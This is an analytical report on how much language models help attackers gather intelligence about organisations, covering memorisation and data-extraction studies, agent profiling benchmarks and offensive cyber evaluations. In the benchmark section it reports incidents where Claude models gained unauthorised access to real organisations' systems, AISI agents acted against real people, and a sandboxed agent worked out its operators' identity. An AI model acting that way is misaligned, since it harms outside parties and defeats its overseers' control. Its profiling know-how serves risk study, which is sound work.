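To write a convincing fraudulent email, an intruder often needs information about an organisation's staff. Neither Malpathak nor Vallet and Monnier tried to count what outsiders can learn about staff. *OSINT Clinic* (Mukhopadhyay, 2024) cites research by Urban and colleagues, who found that more than 83 per cent of the companies they studied exposed enough about their employees to support highly sophisticated email attacks of this kind. If that is typical, a language model has limited room to find more basic facts about staff, though it could still collect them faster.

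Names and job titles are often easy to find but hard to confirm. Mukhopadhyay notes that investigators struggle to verify public data because sources are unreliable. A profile may stay online long after its owner has left the organisation, whereas records in a scan database are dated.

### What makes a baseline fair

The apparent uplift can be several times larger or smaller depending on which sources the comparison group can use. Suppose a researcher finds 4 true facts about Quillmere by scanning alone, and 12 by also using job advertisements, staff profiles and public code. Adding a language model raises the total to 14, so the model has added 2 facts. If the comparison group could only scan, the trial would measure an uplift of 10 facts, including 8 that the researcher could find without the model.

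A fair baseline therefore includes every kind of source in the first table, along with search engines, web archives and more than one scan database. This breadth is especially important because a model may have been trained on the same pages or may find them by searching the web.

The baseline should also include existing automation. Malpathak did not need a language model to extract technologies from advertisements, profiles and code, since ordinary programs could match the text against a list of known names. A model that reads two hundred job advertisements in a minute should be compared with such a program as well as with a person reading them one by one. The model may still do better on wording that the list does not include.

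The people in the two groups need similar skill and enough time to do the research. Mukhopadhyay's six students had three months of training in open-source research before the first workshop, and a novice with a search engine would be a much weaker baseline than any of them. A short time limit also favours the group with the model, because reading by hand is slow. Recording what each group has found after an hour and again after several days would help show whether the model only speeds up the work or also lets people find things they otherwise couldn't.

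Both groups should work over the same period, because many of the maritime findings disappeared within eight months. The groups also need the same access to paid services. Censys, for example, gives some researchers only delayed or partial data, so two people using the same database may get different results.

Finally, the organisation has to check the results and supply the facts nobody found, because a list compiled from public sources is not enough to calculate precision or recall.

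## What does a model remember about an organisation from its training data?

Language models train on many of the same web pages and code projects that a researcher would search by hand. Research on memorisation suggests that they can reproduce only a small share of the contact details and keys in that material, and almost none when given little more than a name. No published study appears to have measured how much models remember about particular organisations' computer systems.

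### How an organisation's details get into training data

Developers collect enormous amounts of text from the web and public code projects, mostly without regard to which organisations it mentions. This text could include details about Quillmere Ferries because one of its programmers published code with a work email address in the comments, or because a supplier listed the company as a customer.

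*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) reports a search of the Pile, an open training set of 383 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The Pile contains an estimated 12.6 million instances of email addresses and 4.4 million of IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet.

Developers can filter out some of this, but filters work best on text with a recognisable form. Even phone numbers are hard to identify accurately. Subramani and colleagues' software flagged about 1.3 million strings as North American phone numbers without a country code, but they estimate that only 22 per cent were real. The name of a supplier or a security product has no standard form, and developers would have no reason to make a privacy filter remove it. Filtering is therefore probably better at removing email addresses and access keys than facts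 about an organisation's software.

Most of this material is public, so a careful researcher could in principle find it without a model. The main exception may be code that people write with AI assistants. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* that model developers increasingly train on users' coding sessions, which could include details that an organisation never published.

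### Why a model memorises some details and not others

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the next token more accurately. Most of the improvement comes from learning general patterns, but if the same string appears often enough in the training data, the model can learn to reproduce it exactly.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on what makes models memorise text. They trained their own models, inserting biographies, book passages and other texts into the training data. They chose at random how many times each text appeared, from zero to 256, so differences in the texts themselves can't easily explain the results. The models memorised texts better when they appeared more often, and a model with 8 billion parameters needed fewer repetitions than one with 1 billion. The same number of copies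 had less effect in a training set of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion.

Memorisation also depended on when in training the texts appeared. When Wei and colleagues inserted them only during the first quarter, the finished model had forgotten them. Inserting them only during the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading them throughout training.

Much of the text that repeats most often is of no use to an intruder. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) reports that software licences are by far the most commonly memorised snippets in code models. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that a multilingual model, given half of each of 965 training documents, rarely reproduced the rest. One exception was an Estonian medical text that appeared five times in the data, as well as in translation.

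Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data, and *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists rare or unique sequences as more likely to be memorised too. Still, a model is much more likely to have memorised the address at the bottom of every Quillmere press release than a product mentioned in one job advertisement.

Subramani and colleagues measured the effect of model size on real contact details. They gave six models, all trained on the Pile, up to 80 tokens of the text that came before an email address, phone number or IP address, and counted how often each model reproduced the item exactly. Results for four of the models were as follows:

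| Parameters | Email addresses reproduced | IP addresses reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.3% | 4.7% |
| 1 billion | 12.6% | 7.9% |
| 2.8 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% |
| 6.9 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% |

IP addresses are the closest these experiments come to details of an organisation's infrastructure. However, the whole test used only 483 items and did not record which organisation, if any, each address belonged to. The trend also may not hold for today's largest models. They have many more parameters, which should increase memorisation, but they also train on far more text, which should dilute any one detail.

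### The OLMo and Dolma study

Outsiders can rarely check what a model has memorised, because most developers keep their training data private. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes both its OLMo models and Dolma, the data it trains them on. In *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation*, Rabin, McGregor and Judd (2025) used this access to compare two releases, OLMo-7B and the newer OLMo-7B-v1.7, which were trained on different versions of Dolma.

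Researchers searched the code in two versions of Ai2's training data for email addresses, phone numbers and secret keys. The older version had about 90 million snippets of code and the newer had 94 million. For the newer version, Ai2 had switched to a source of code whose creators had removed more duplicates and filtered out personal information. It had 91 per cent fewer snippets with email addresses and 65 per cent fewer with keys. The number of likely phone numbers rose by 69 per cent, apparently because nobody had filtered for them.

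Rabin and colleagues then tested two ways a model might disclose these items. In unintentional disclosure, someone makes an ordinary request and happens to receive sensitive information. They simulated this with programming and mathematics tasks, and counted any email address, phone number or key in the output that was also in the training data. In malicious disclosure, someone who already has part of the training text tries to recover a missing item. To simulate this, they gave the model code from the training data without the sensitive item, and counted only that exact item as a success.

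The study's results are given as pass@k, the share of prompts for which the model discloses something in at least one of k attempts. Suppose a tester tries 100 prompts ten times each, and 10 of the 1,000 answers contain a secret. Pass@1 is 10/1,000, or 1 per cent. If all ten disclosures came from the same prompt, pass@10 is also 1 per cent, because only one prompt in 100 ever succeeded. If they came from ten different prompts, pass@10 is 10 per cent.

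| Type of disclosure | Prompts | Pass@1 | Pass@10, older model | Pass@10, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | 7,973 | At most 0.05% | 0.54% | 0.1% |
| Deliberate | 9,711 | At most 0.63% | About 1.9% | 2.41% |

Accidental and deliberate disclosure were both rare. The older model's pass@10 for accidental disclosure was about ten times the highest pass@1, the largest ratio possible, so these disclosures must have been scattered across many prompts. For deliberate disclosure the ratio was only about four, which suggests that the model had memorised a few items well enough to reproduce them repeatedly and that further attempts at the rest would mostly have failed.

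### Why deliberate disclosure rose when the data got cleaner

Rabin and colleagues expected the newer model to disclose less of everything. Accidental disclosure fell by about four-fifths, but deliberate disclosure rose by 29 per cent. The extra phone numbers explain only part of the rise. The newer model disclosed phone numbers more often under several ways of prompting, but with the most effective one it also disclosed keys at a higher rate, although its training data contained far fewer keys.

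One likely reason is that the two rates measure different things. The accidental rate is the share of ordinary requests that produce any sensitive item, so it should fall when filtering leaves fewer items in the training data. The deliberate rate is the share of tested items that someone can recover, and the tested items are all ones the filter missed. Suppose an older training set contains 1,000 keys and a tester can recover 2 per cent of them, or 20. If a newer, filtered set contains 400 keys and the tester can recover 3 per cent of them, or 12, filtering has reduced the number of recoverable keys even though the deliberate rate has risen by half.

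The two models were also tested on different items, because each set came from that model's own training data. A different mix of phone numbers, emails and keys could change the average even if both models had the same recall rate for each type. Rabin and colleagues describe their search for causes as exploratory, and no subgroup had more than a few dozen successes among thousands of trials. The study is good evidence that cleaner data does not guarantee a lower rate of deliberate disclosure, but it is weak evidence about what caused the result.

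### Starting with only a name

For the 2.41 per cent figure, the tester gave the model surrounding text from the training data, so it is not the chance that a model will reveal an organisation's key to someone who asks for it. An intruder interested in Quillmere would normally start with the company's name. Someone who already had the surrounding code could often find the original file and would not need the model. The study also counted only emails, phone numbers and keys, so it does not measure what models remember about network layouts or lists of software.

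Other experiments suggest that a name alone is a much less effective prompt. When Wei and colleagues supplied most of a biography that had appeared 16 times in the smaller training set, their larger model filled in the missing details almost perfectly. It was much less accurate when given only the person's name.

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates with real contact details in 32 languages. Given the text that came before each item, the largest of the three models tested reproduced 1.08 per cent of email addresses and 0.23 per cent of phone numbers. Given only a person's name, or a name and one other contact detail, no model reproduced more than 0.06 per cent of email addresses or 0.01 per cent of phone numbers. About 80 per cent of the successful email answers were Gmail addresses, most of them similar to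 the person's name, so the models may have guessed even these.

The 1.08 per cent is far below the 19.6 per cent that Subramani and colleagues found for email addresses. The models and training data were different, so the gap may have several causes. But Luo and colleagues also found that, in the typical successful case, the supplied text already contained most of the answer. High rates from earlier tests may therefore include many items that a model worked out from the prompt rather than remembered.

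A model may recall a fact more easily from an organisation's name alone if many sources describe that fact in different words. Wei and colleagues trained one model on varied paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. At high levels of repetition, the 8-billion-parameter version was better at recovering details from a name alone than a model trained on exact copies. A model could plausibly recall a large bank's cloud provider this way if the trade press has covered the choice for years, but it is unlikely to recall such a detail about a ferry company that appears only in one supplier's case study.

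Most people don't prompt a model with text from its training data, and other prompts may draw out much less copied text. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested three open models, including the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3. When the prompts were everyday sentences, less than 1 per cent of outputs contained a passage of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. The figure was 1.4 to 2.8 per cent for sentences close in subject to the training data, and 9.0 to 13.6 per cent for actual training text. Barmina and colleagues left prompts that name a document's topic, title or author for future work, though these would be the closest match to a question about a named organisation. They also tested only base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot.

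### Larger code models

A model can remember what a piece of code does without remembering its wording, and a search for matching text would miss this. Meeus and colleagues tested for this kind of memory in four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model the start of a function (a self-contained piece of code) from its training data, then checked whether the model's version produced the same results as the original when run on the same inputs. To rule out ordinary programming skill, they counted a function as remembered only if an earlier or related model without the same training on that code failed the test.

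Between 0.3 and 3.4 per cent of the functions passed but looked quite different from the original. In one case, OLMo 3 restructured the code of a function with fixed values for particular cities but reproduced its behaviour. An organisation's software can contain fixed values too, so studies that look only for exact copies may underestimate what models retain. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 retained the behaviour of 20 to 70 per cent more functions than the 7-billion-parameter version, depending on the dataset.

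These rates apply to functions chosen because they contained meaningful logic, and the models again received code from the training data. The rates don't show that a model could describe a named company's software.

### What commercial models know about companies

Researchers have also recovered memorised training text from deployed proprietary models, including large parts of copyrighted books, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Meeus and colleagues also note that OpenAI withdrew support for a well-known programming benchmark after finding that leading models reproduced the published solutions almost word for word. Unlike books and popular programming problems, however, most facts about an organisation's systems do not have many copies online.

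The most direct evidence about companies concerns basic facts. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (Havaldar and Santus, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and four other models on the industry, founding year, headquarters and key people of 2,135 companies from 15 stock market indices. Without any supporting text, the models were more accurate about companies in large English-speaking markets than about those in smaller or less-documented ones. They were also more accurate about larger companies, but company size did not fully explain the differences between markets.

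That is an easy test of memory. The facts came from Wikipedia, and every question offered four answers, so a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. A model would probably score worse on questions about Quillmere than on questions about even the smallest listed company, and Quillmere's choice of security software is much more obscure than the location of its headquarters.

In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked models more than 197,000 questions about the finances of listed US companies. The models gave more correct answers about larger companies but were also more likely to make up figures for them. A model may therefore make more true statements about a well-known organisation without a larger share of its statements being true.

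The nearest thing to a test of infrastructure recall is *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, in which the security company Netcraft asked a model where to log in to the services of 50 brands. ThaiCERT's *Experts Warn of New Phishing Threats Using LLMs* (2025) identifies the model as GPT-4.1. The model gave 131 website addresses, 34 per cent of which did not belong to the brand in question. Most of the wrong addresses were unregistered or inactive, and the others belonged to unrelated businesses.

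A precision of about 66 per cent is poor for such an easy question, since these were well-known brands and companies want customers to find their login pages. The result is evidence about memory only if the model answered without searching the web. Netcraft also did not measure what share of each brand's real addresses the model could name, because it was studying the danger to customers whom a model sends to the wrong site.

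None of these studies tested what a model recalls about the internal software, network or security products of a list of organisations by checking its answers with the organisations themselves. The low rates for contact details suggest that a model would recall little about a small company. The results could be quite different for large, heavily documented organisations, but nobody seems to have published any.

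### Why remembered facts may be out of date

A model's training data ends at a cutoff date, usually months before release, and people may use the model for years afterwards. *CAME* (2026), a September 2026 study of revenue forecasting, used a version of GPT-4.1 mini that OpenAI released in April 2025 with a reported cutoff of June 2024. The model's newest training data was therefore about ten months old at release and 27 months old when the study appeared.

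Some facts are much more likely than others to still be true after that long. A founding year doesn't change, but staff leave and companies replace their software. Just over half of the rechecked serious findings in the French maritime study had disappeared after eight months, and at that rate only about 8 per cent would remain after 27 months. Weaknesses probably disappear faster than ordinary facts go out of date, because organisations have a reason to fix them.

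Repetition can make the problem worse. If Quillmere changed its booking system shortly before the cutoff, dozens of older pages might name the previous supplier and only one the new supplier. The model would be more likely to have memorised the previous supplier's name. An answer from memory also often comes with no indication of how old the information is.

Studies of memorisation don't measure whether the facts a model remembers are still true, because they compare its output with its training data. Suppose a model states ten facts about the company Quillmere exactly as they appeared in training data from 2024, and four have since changed. A memorisation test would count all ten as correct, although only six are still true.

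## What does web search add to what a model can find out?

A model with web search doesn't need to remember anything about its subject, so a test of retrieval measures how well it finds, combines and checks public information. In the published tests, some models that knew almost nothing about a person from memory found many correct facts online. But most of the people were academics, and the facts were mostly contact details and career histories rather than details of an organisation's computer systems.

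### What goes in and what comes out

A tester usually supplies a name and an employer. The model searches the web, reads some of the results and returns a list of facts, which people then check. The list may omit a fact because the model never found the right page, or include an error because the model misread a page or found one about somebody else with the same name.

Models usually do worse when they have to find a page before reading it than when they are given the text. In *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures* (2024), GPT-4 extracted email addresses with 100 per cent accuracy and phone numbers with 98 per cent from synthetic personal profiles it was given.

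### Contact details for computer science professors

The best-known test, reported in *When LLMs Go Online* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025), covered computer science professors at ten highly ranked universities. Given only a university's name, a model had to list the professors and then find each one's email address, phone number, office and personal web page.

Kim and colleagues compared models with no web access, models that saw only short excerpts from search results, and models that could also open pages and follow links. The last group generally did best. Google's Gemini refused the task, but the other two models, both available in July 2024, produced these results:

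| Item | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Professors correctly named | 570 | 612 |
| Email address | 95.9% | 94.6% |
| Office | 91.2% | 88.6% |
| Personal web page | 77.7% | 92.0% |
| Phone number | 71.4% | 62.4% |

Kim and colleagues describe GPT-4o's 95.9 per cent for email addresses as precision, which is not quite the right word. They asked for each professor's details five times and counted a success if at least one answer matched information online, so four wrong email addresses and one right one would count as a success.

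This scoring is the same idea as pass@k, with k equal to 5, and it can make a model look much more reliable than it is. If the five attempts were independent, a model that was right only 47 per cent of the time would score about 96 per cent:

1 − (1 − 0.47)⁵ ≈ 0.96

For phone numbers, a success rate of about 22 per cent per attempt would be enough to reach 71 per cent if attempts were independent. Attempts for the same professor probably tended to succeed or fail together, so the real rates per attempt were probably higher. The percentages cover only professors the model had already named, so they do not measure the share of all the professors' email addresses that it found.

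Without web access, Claude correctly named 795 professors, more than it found online, but it also gave 589 wrong names. Students were much harder to name from memory. When Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the members of 50 professors' research groups, its precision and recall were both 99 per cent if it could open web pages, and no higher than 28 per cent if it could not.

Most employees of an ordinary company are probably more like the students than the professors, so web access should make a large difference for them too. But in the student test, the model received the address of each professor's web page, and the checkers took the students listed on those pages as the correct answer. The 99 per cent therefore measures how well GPT-4o could explore a website that contained the answer, which is easier than finding facts scattered across the web.

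The study measures what web access adds to a model, rather than what a model adds to a person with a search engine. Kim and colleagues report that GPT-4o averaged less than ten seconds and about two cents per task. They note that ordinary data-collecting programs usually have to be adapted to each website, so a model's flexibility may be part of its advantage.

### From whole profiles to individual facts

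An earlier study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), compared a model with people, but on a very small scale. It used GPT-4o to research participants in an email experiment, most of whom were connected to universities. The researchers judged 88 per cent of the profiles correct and sufficient. Another 8 per cent described the right person but contained little useful information, and 4 per cent described the wrong person.

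The scores probably cover the 51 participants whose emails were based on these profiles, which would mean only two cases of mistaken identity. Participants had already supplied their affiliation and field of work, which Heiding and colleagues say made it easy to identify people with common names. The researchers scored each profile as a whole, so the 88 per cent is not the share of individual facts that were true.

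To compare timings, Heiding and colleagues wrote four profiles by hand, which took an average of 23 minutes and 27 seconds of research each. Checking and correcting an automated profile took about one minute, roughly 95 per cent less time. Four profiles are too few for a reliable average, and the people who wrote them had also designed the automated system. The exact percentage is therefore unreliable, but the saving is so large that some of it would probably remain in a better test.

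*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improved on this by checking individual facts and comparing the models with human experts. The models and the experts tried to learn as much as possible about 30 first authors from a computer science conference, all of whom had consented. The models started with only a name and an employer. Chen and colleagues also built an agent for the task and ran it with several models.

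| Method | Facts reported per person | Share correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 3.7 | 0% | 4 seconds |
| GPT-4o with search | 7.6 | 71% | 13 seconds |
| GPT-4o with search and extra reasoning | 9.2 | 92% | 4.6 minutes |
| Purpose-built agent with GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92% | 5.3 minutes |
| Purpose-built agent with GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79% | 13.5 minutes |
| Purpose-built agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93% | 20.9 minutes |
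| Human experts | 15.4 | 100% | 18.2 minutes |

GPT-4o got nothing right from memory. Some of the other models' results with and without search are harder to compare, because these models refused 70 to 97 per cent of requests without search and none with it. But DeepSeek V3 never refused, and none of the facts it gave from memory were correct either.

Search did not help every model this much. With search, only 3 per cent of DeepSeek V3's facts were correct, and 8 per cent of those from Qwen3 Coder, another Chinese model. So a result for one model with web access is a poor guide to what another would find.

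With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the purpose-built agent reported about 89 correct facts per person and 7 false ones, while the experts reported 15 correct facts and no false ones. With GPT-4.1, the agent reported about 21 false facts per person. Anyone relying on the results would have to find these errors, and the times in the table do not include that work.

The agent was not always faster than the experts, either. With Gemini, it took nearly three minutes longer per person. Chen and colleagues summarise their results as over 90 per cent accuracy within ten minutes for less than three dollars. The GPT-4o version comes closest to this, but it refused to profile 30 per cent of the people. The three-dollar estimate is for the Gemini version, which took about twice the stated ten minutes.

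The number of facts may also exaggerate the agent's lead. A large share of the facts concerned people's achievements and online presence. There can easily be dozens of these for an academic with many publications, and a human expert may not think each one worth listing. Chen and colleagues checked only the facts that were found, so the study measures precision but not recall.

In a second test, 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds checked what the agent had found about them. The version with GPT-4.1 found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92 per cent of them. This is better evidence of accuracy than an outside checker's judgement, since people know their own lives better. The same version scored 79 per cent on the academics. The gap could be due to differences in the people or in how strictly the two groups of checkers judged the facts.

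### How useful are the extra facts?

A longer profile may not be more useful to an intruder. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) studied 200 public Instagram profiles and found that 10 to 15 posts were enough to capture most of the useful information. By the tenth post, a measure of the new information each post added had fallen almost to zero. The fraudulent emails that models wrote from these posts contained only one or two real details about the person.

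In the same study, the number of different people, places, organisations and other named things mentioned did not level off. Each further post added about 0.6 on average. These extra names might matter little in an email but a great deal to someone trying to identify an organisation's suppliers.

The accuracy of the facts a model finds can matter as much as their number. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 US workers supplied details about their jobs and rated simulated phishing emails that used those details. The emails had four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace to a colleague and a shared project. Each extra level made the emails only 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale, and participants became suspicious when a detail was wrong or didn't fit how their workplace operated. An agent that finds 80 true facts and 21 false ones may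 therefore be less useful than its count of true facts suggests.

### What the studies leave out

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies in July 2026 and treated 37 as its main evidence. Few of the studies tested models on real open-source data. Most used private datasets, so other researchers can't repeat the tests.

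One of the exceptions tested seven chatbots on Twitter posts about cyber security. GPT-4 was good at recognising relevant posts, but all seven chatbots were about 25 per cent worse than specialised programs at extracting specific items, such as the names of attackers and malicious software. This is much less impressive than the near-perfect extraction from synthetic profiles.

Only one open-source intelligence system in the survey had a measured rate of made-up claims, which was 4 per cent. It worked from a private, purpose-built collection of documents and failed to complete 11 per cent of its tasks. The open web is likely to be harder, and Chen and colleagues' agent made more errors there.

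Several kinds of source remain almost untested:

- **The dark web:** only one working system covered these sites, which people need special software to reach, and its developers reported no accuracy figures.
- **Encrypted messaging:** no study focused on it.
- **Languages other than English:** no study tested them at scale.
- **Manipulated sources:** no study tested an agent on information that somebody had deliberately falsified.

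The last gap matters because an organisation could plant false details about itself. Chen and colleagues tried something similar by adding invented facts and misleading instructions to personal pages, but these almost never fooled their agent. More carefully written falsehoods might work more often.

Palmieri and colleagues' totals are only a rough guide to the field. The researchers chose the studies by hand, and 14 of the 74 concern unrelated subjects such as quantum computing and surgery. They also call the lead author's own system the collection's "central paper".

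The profiling studies mostly use academics, partly for practical reasons. *PiMRef* (2025), which used 681 researchers' profiles to create test emails, calls such profiles a "measurable and ethically manageable proxy" for other people. But academics publish far more about their work than most employees do. Chen and colleagues chose academics for this reason and regard the results as close to a worst case.

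The larger gap is that none of these profiling tests scored a model on whether it could name a company's security products, the supplier of its booking system or the services it exposes to the internet. Tests on consenting organisations, such as the UK government's scan of its own public code, come closer to measuring this.

Results for contact details may not carry over to facts such as which security products an organisation uses. Universities publish professors' email addresses, often on a page that lists everyone in the department. Quillmere Ferries has no reason to publish a list of its security products, so a model would have to assemble one from job advertisements, staff profiles and suppliers' announcements. It would probably find a smaller share of the facts and make more mistakes. Its advantage over a person could still be larger, because there would be more pages to read.

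### If everything was already public

Every true fact that a model copied from the web in these tests was already public, so a person with enough time could in principle have found it. On this view, the main gain is that one person can work faster and cover more targets.

Suppose an intruder wants to profile one employee of Quillmere. At the average speeds in Chen and colleagues' study, the agent with GPT-4o would finish about 13 minutes sooner than a human expert, which hardly matters. Profiling 500 people at many companies would take the expert about 152 hours, or nearly four working weeks. The agent would take about 44 hours with little human effort, and the intruder could run several copies at once. Conventional programs might provide part of this gain.

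Chen and colleagues argue that making facts easy to combine creates a risk of its own, which they call the mosaic effect. Facts that are harmless separately can together reveal something that no single source contains. The agent used a long series of one volunteer's ordinary social media posts to work out a weekly travel routine, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. The volunteer confirmed all of this. An agent could combine an organisation's pages in the same way, for example to work out when the engineer responsible for a product was away.

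Chen and colleagues asked 60 people about similar scenarios. The participants rated conclusions drawn from several sources as more invasive than facts taken from one, but they disagreed widely about whether investigating public information invades privacy at all.

European law supports part of the objection. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) points out that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people rights over their personal data even when it is already online. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) adds that the law sets strict requirements for automated profiling. These rules protect Quillmere's staff but not facts about its booking system, and an intruder is unlikely to follow them.

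Combining facts also compounds errors. If each fact has a 93 per cent chance of being true and errors are independent, there is only about a 70 per cent chance that all five facts behind a conclusion are true (0.93⁵ ≈ 0.70). An intruder who acts on such conclusions without checking them will often be wrong.

A patient person could have drawn the same conclusions from the same pages, so the disagreement is largely about whether anyone would have bothered. A state intelligence service would presumably study a defence ministry anyway, but a small ferry company may have been safe mainly because nobody thought it worth several days of reading. If a model reduces that work to a few minutes and a few dollars, the company's risk could rise considerably even though the model found only public information.

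## What do cyber benchmarks measure when the target is invented?

Most published tests of models' hacking skills use companies and networks invented for the test. These benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring method) measure how well a model can investigate an unfamiliar target. They can't measure what the model remembers or could look up about a named organisation, because no public information exists about an invented company.

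### Why testers invent their targets

The most obvious reason to invent a target is safety, because an agent that practises on a real company could damage it. Agents have sometimes reached real organisations without the testers intending it. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three by searching roughly 141,000 test transcripts, and the fourth among transcripts that the search had missed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. An invented target is safer only if the agent can't get out of the test network.

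Invented targets also make a test repeatable. Real organisations change, as the French maritime study showed, but testers can restore a simulated network to the same state before every attempt, so every model faces the same problem. Testers also know every fact about the network, which makes recall much easier to calculate than for a real company. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on how AISI developed its tests, adds that the institute often has only a short time with a new model before release. This favours tests that run automatically.

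The third reason is contamination, the presence of test answers in a model's training data. Contamination inflates the score because the model can repeat a published solution instead of working one out. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of skill at exploiting known software flaws. It scored only 39 per cent on a benchmark rebuilt without historical flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The rebuilt tasks may be harder, so contamination need not explain the whole gap.

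Many testers also keep their tasks private. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which should also help keep the answers out of training data.

For reconnaissance, however, an intruder would want some of the information that testers try to exclude. If a model learned in training that a bank uses a certain security product, that knowledge would spoil a test of general skill but should count in a test of target-specific uplift.

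### What an invented target leaves out

Suppose a tester builds a simulated version of Quillmere Ferries, with a website, ten employees and a booking system, and plants 20 facts for a model to discover. The model can only guess these facts before it sees the simulation. If it then finds 15 of them, it has shown that it can read, search and combine the material it was given.

With a real ferry company, the model might remember one or two facts, and perhaps only eight of the 20 would be online. It would have to find those eight among outdated pages and pages about similarly named companies. A simulated website avoids most of this difficulty unless the designer deliberately adds it. The simulation could therefore overestimate a model's help against an obscure company, whose real facts are hard to find, and underestimate it against a famous one that the model already knows about.

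In some tests, the only real organisation is the one running the test. AISI put an agent in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to see what it could learn there. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. Unlike an ordinary benchmark, this test yielded true facts about a real organisation, but the agent found them in traces inside AISI's own systems rather than in public sources.

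Invented companies are still a useful comparison group for real ones, because they show how well a model does without any knowledge of the target.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) developed a four-stage framework for estimating how much AI could reduce the cost of an attack. Reconnaissance is prominent in the early stages.

They first chose representative attack chains using Google's catalogue of misuse, incident records from Mandiant and a public database of major attacks. They favoured attacks that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI, and ended up with seven types, including phishing, malware and attacks on previously unknown flaws.

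The second stage was a search for bottlenecks, the steps that cost attackers most. Ten offensive security experts at Google estimated how many working days a Google specialist of median skill would need to repeat 13 famous attacks without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into money at $500,000 a year and counted a step as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 per cent of the total.

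| Step | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

The shares add up to about 100 per cent, so they appear to be averages over all 13 attacks. On these figures, a model that halved the cost of reconnaissance would make an average attack nearly 10 per cent cheaper, a much larger saving than in the earlier example, where reconnaissance took one day in thirty. The average cost of reconnaissance was $44,800, or about a month of the specialist's salary.

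Employees of one company made these estimates, and for six of the attacks only one expert made them, with a second giving feedback. The attacks, such as the theft of data from Equifax, were also exceptionally damaging, and an ordinary criminal may spend far less time studying a victim. Rodriguez and colleagues do not divide the reconnaissance figure into work done before and after the break-in.

In the third stage, testers design a task for each bottleneck and measure how much easier a model makes the task. The proposed measures are the time taken compared with a person or ordinary tools, the success rate, the skill the user still needs, and how easily the model can repeat the work on other targets. The fourth stage combines these measures into a single "cost differential score". The comparison with ordinary tools would make the score close to a measure of uplift.

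The tests that Rodriguez and colleagues actually ran were simpler. They used 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges from Pattern Labs (now called Irregular), in which a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Gemini 2.0 Flash, then an experimental model, could issue up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50: both of the simplest, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones.

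| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and attribution | 40% |
| Developing malicious software | 30% |
| Information gathering and reconnaissance | 11.11% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6.25% |

The reconnaissance score is exactly one in nine, so it may come from as few as nine challenges. If so, one more success would have doubled it. The category combines open-source intelligence with network exploration. Rodriguez and colleagues list mostly technical sample techniques under reconnaissance, and none concerns an organisation's staff or suppliers.

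Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that existing evaluations concentrate on exploiting vulnerabilities, and that AI shows significant potential in "under-researched phases like reconnaissance". The expert survey supports more research on reconnaissance, since it was one of the costliest steps. But the 11.11 per cent score is poor evidence of potential, and the results don't measure time or money saved.

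The score is also out of date. In 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 of Irregular's medium and hard single-task challenges at least once, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Its average success rate was 98 per cent in the group that includes mapping networks. The challenges may have been different, so the two results don't give an exact rate of improvement.

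### CyScenarioBench

Single challenges don't require a model to carry information from one step of an attack to the next. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes an attempt to build a benchmark that does. Irregular starts with a real incident and works out what the attackers decided and what limited their choices. It turns this into an attack tree, a diagram of alternative routes to a goal with the conditions for each step, and then builds a new environment to match.

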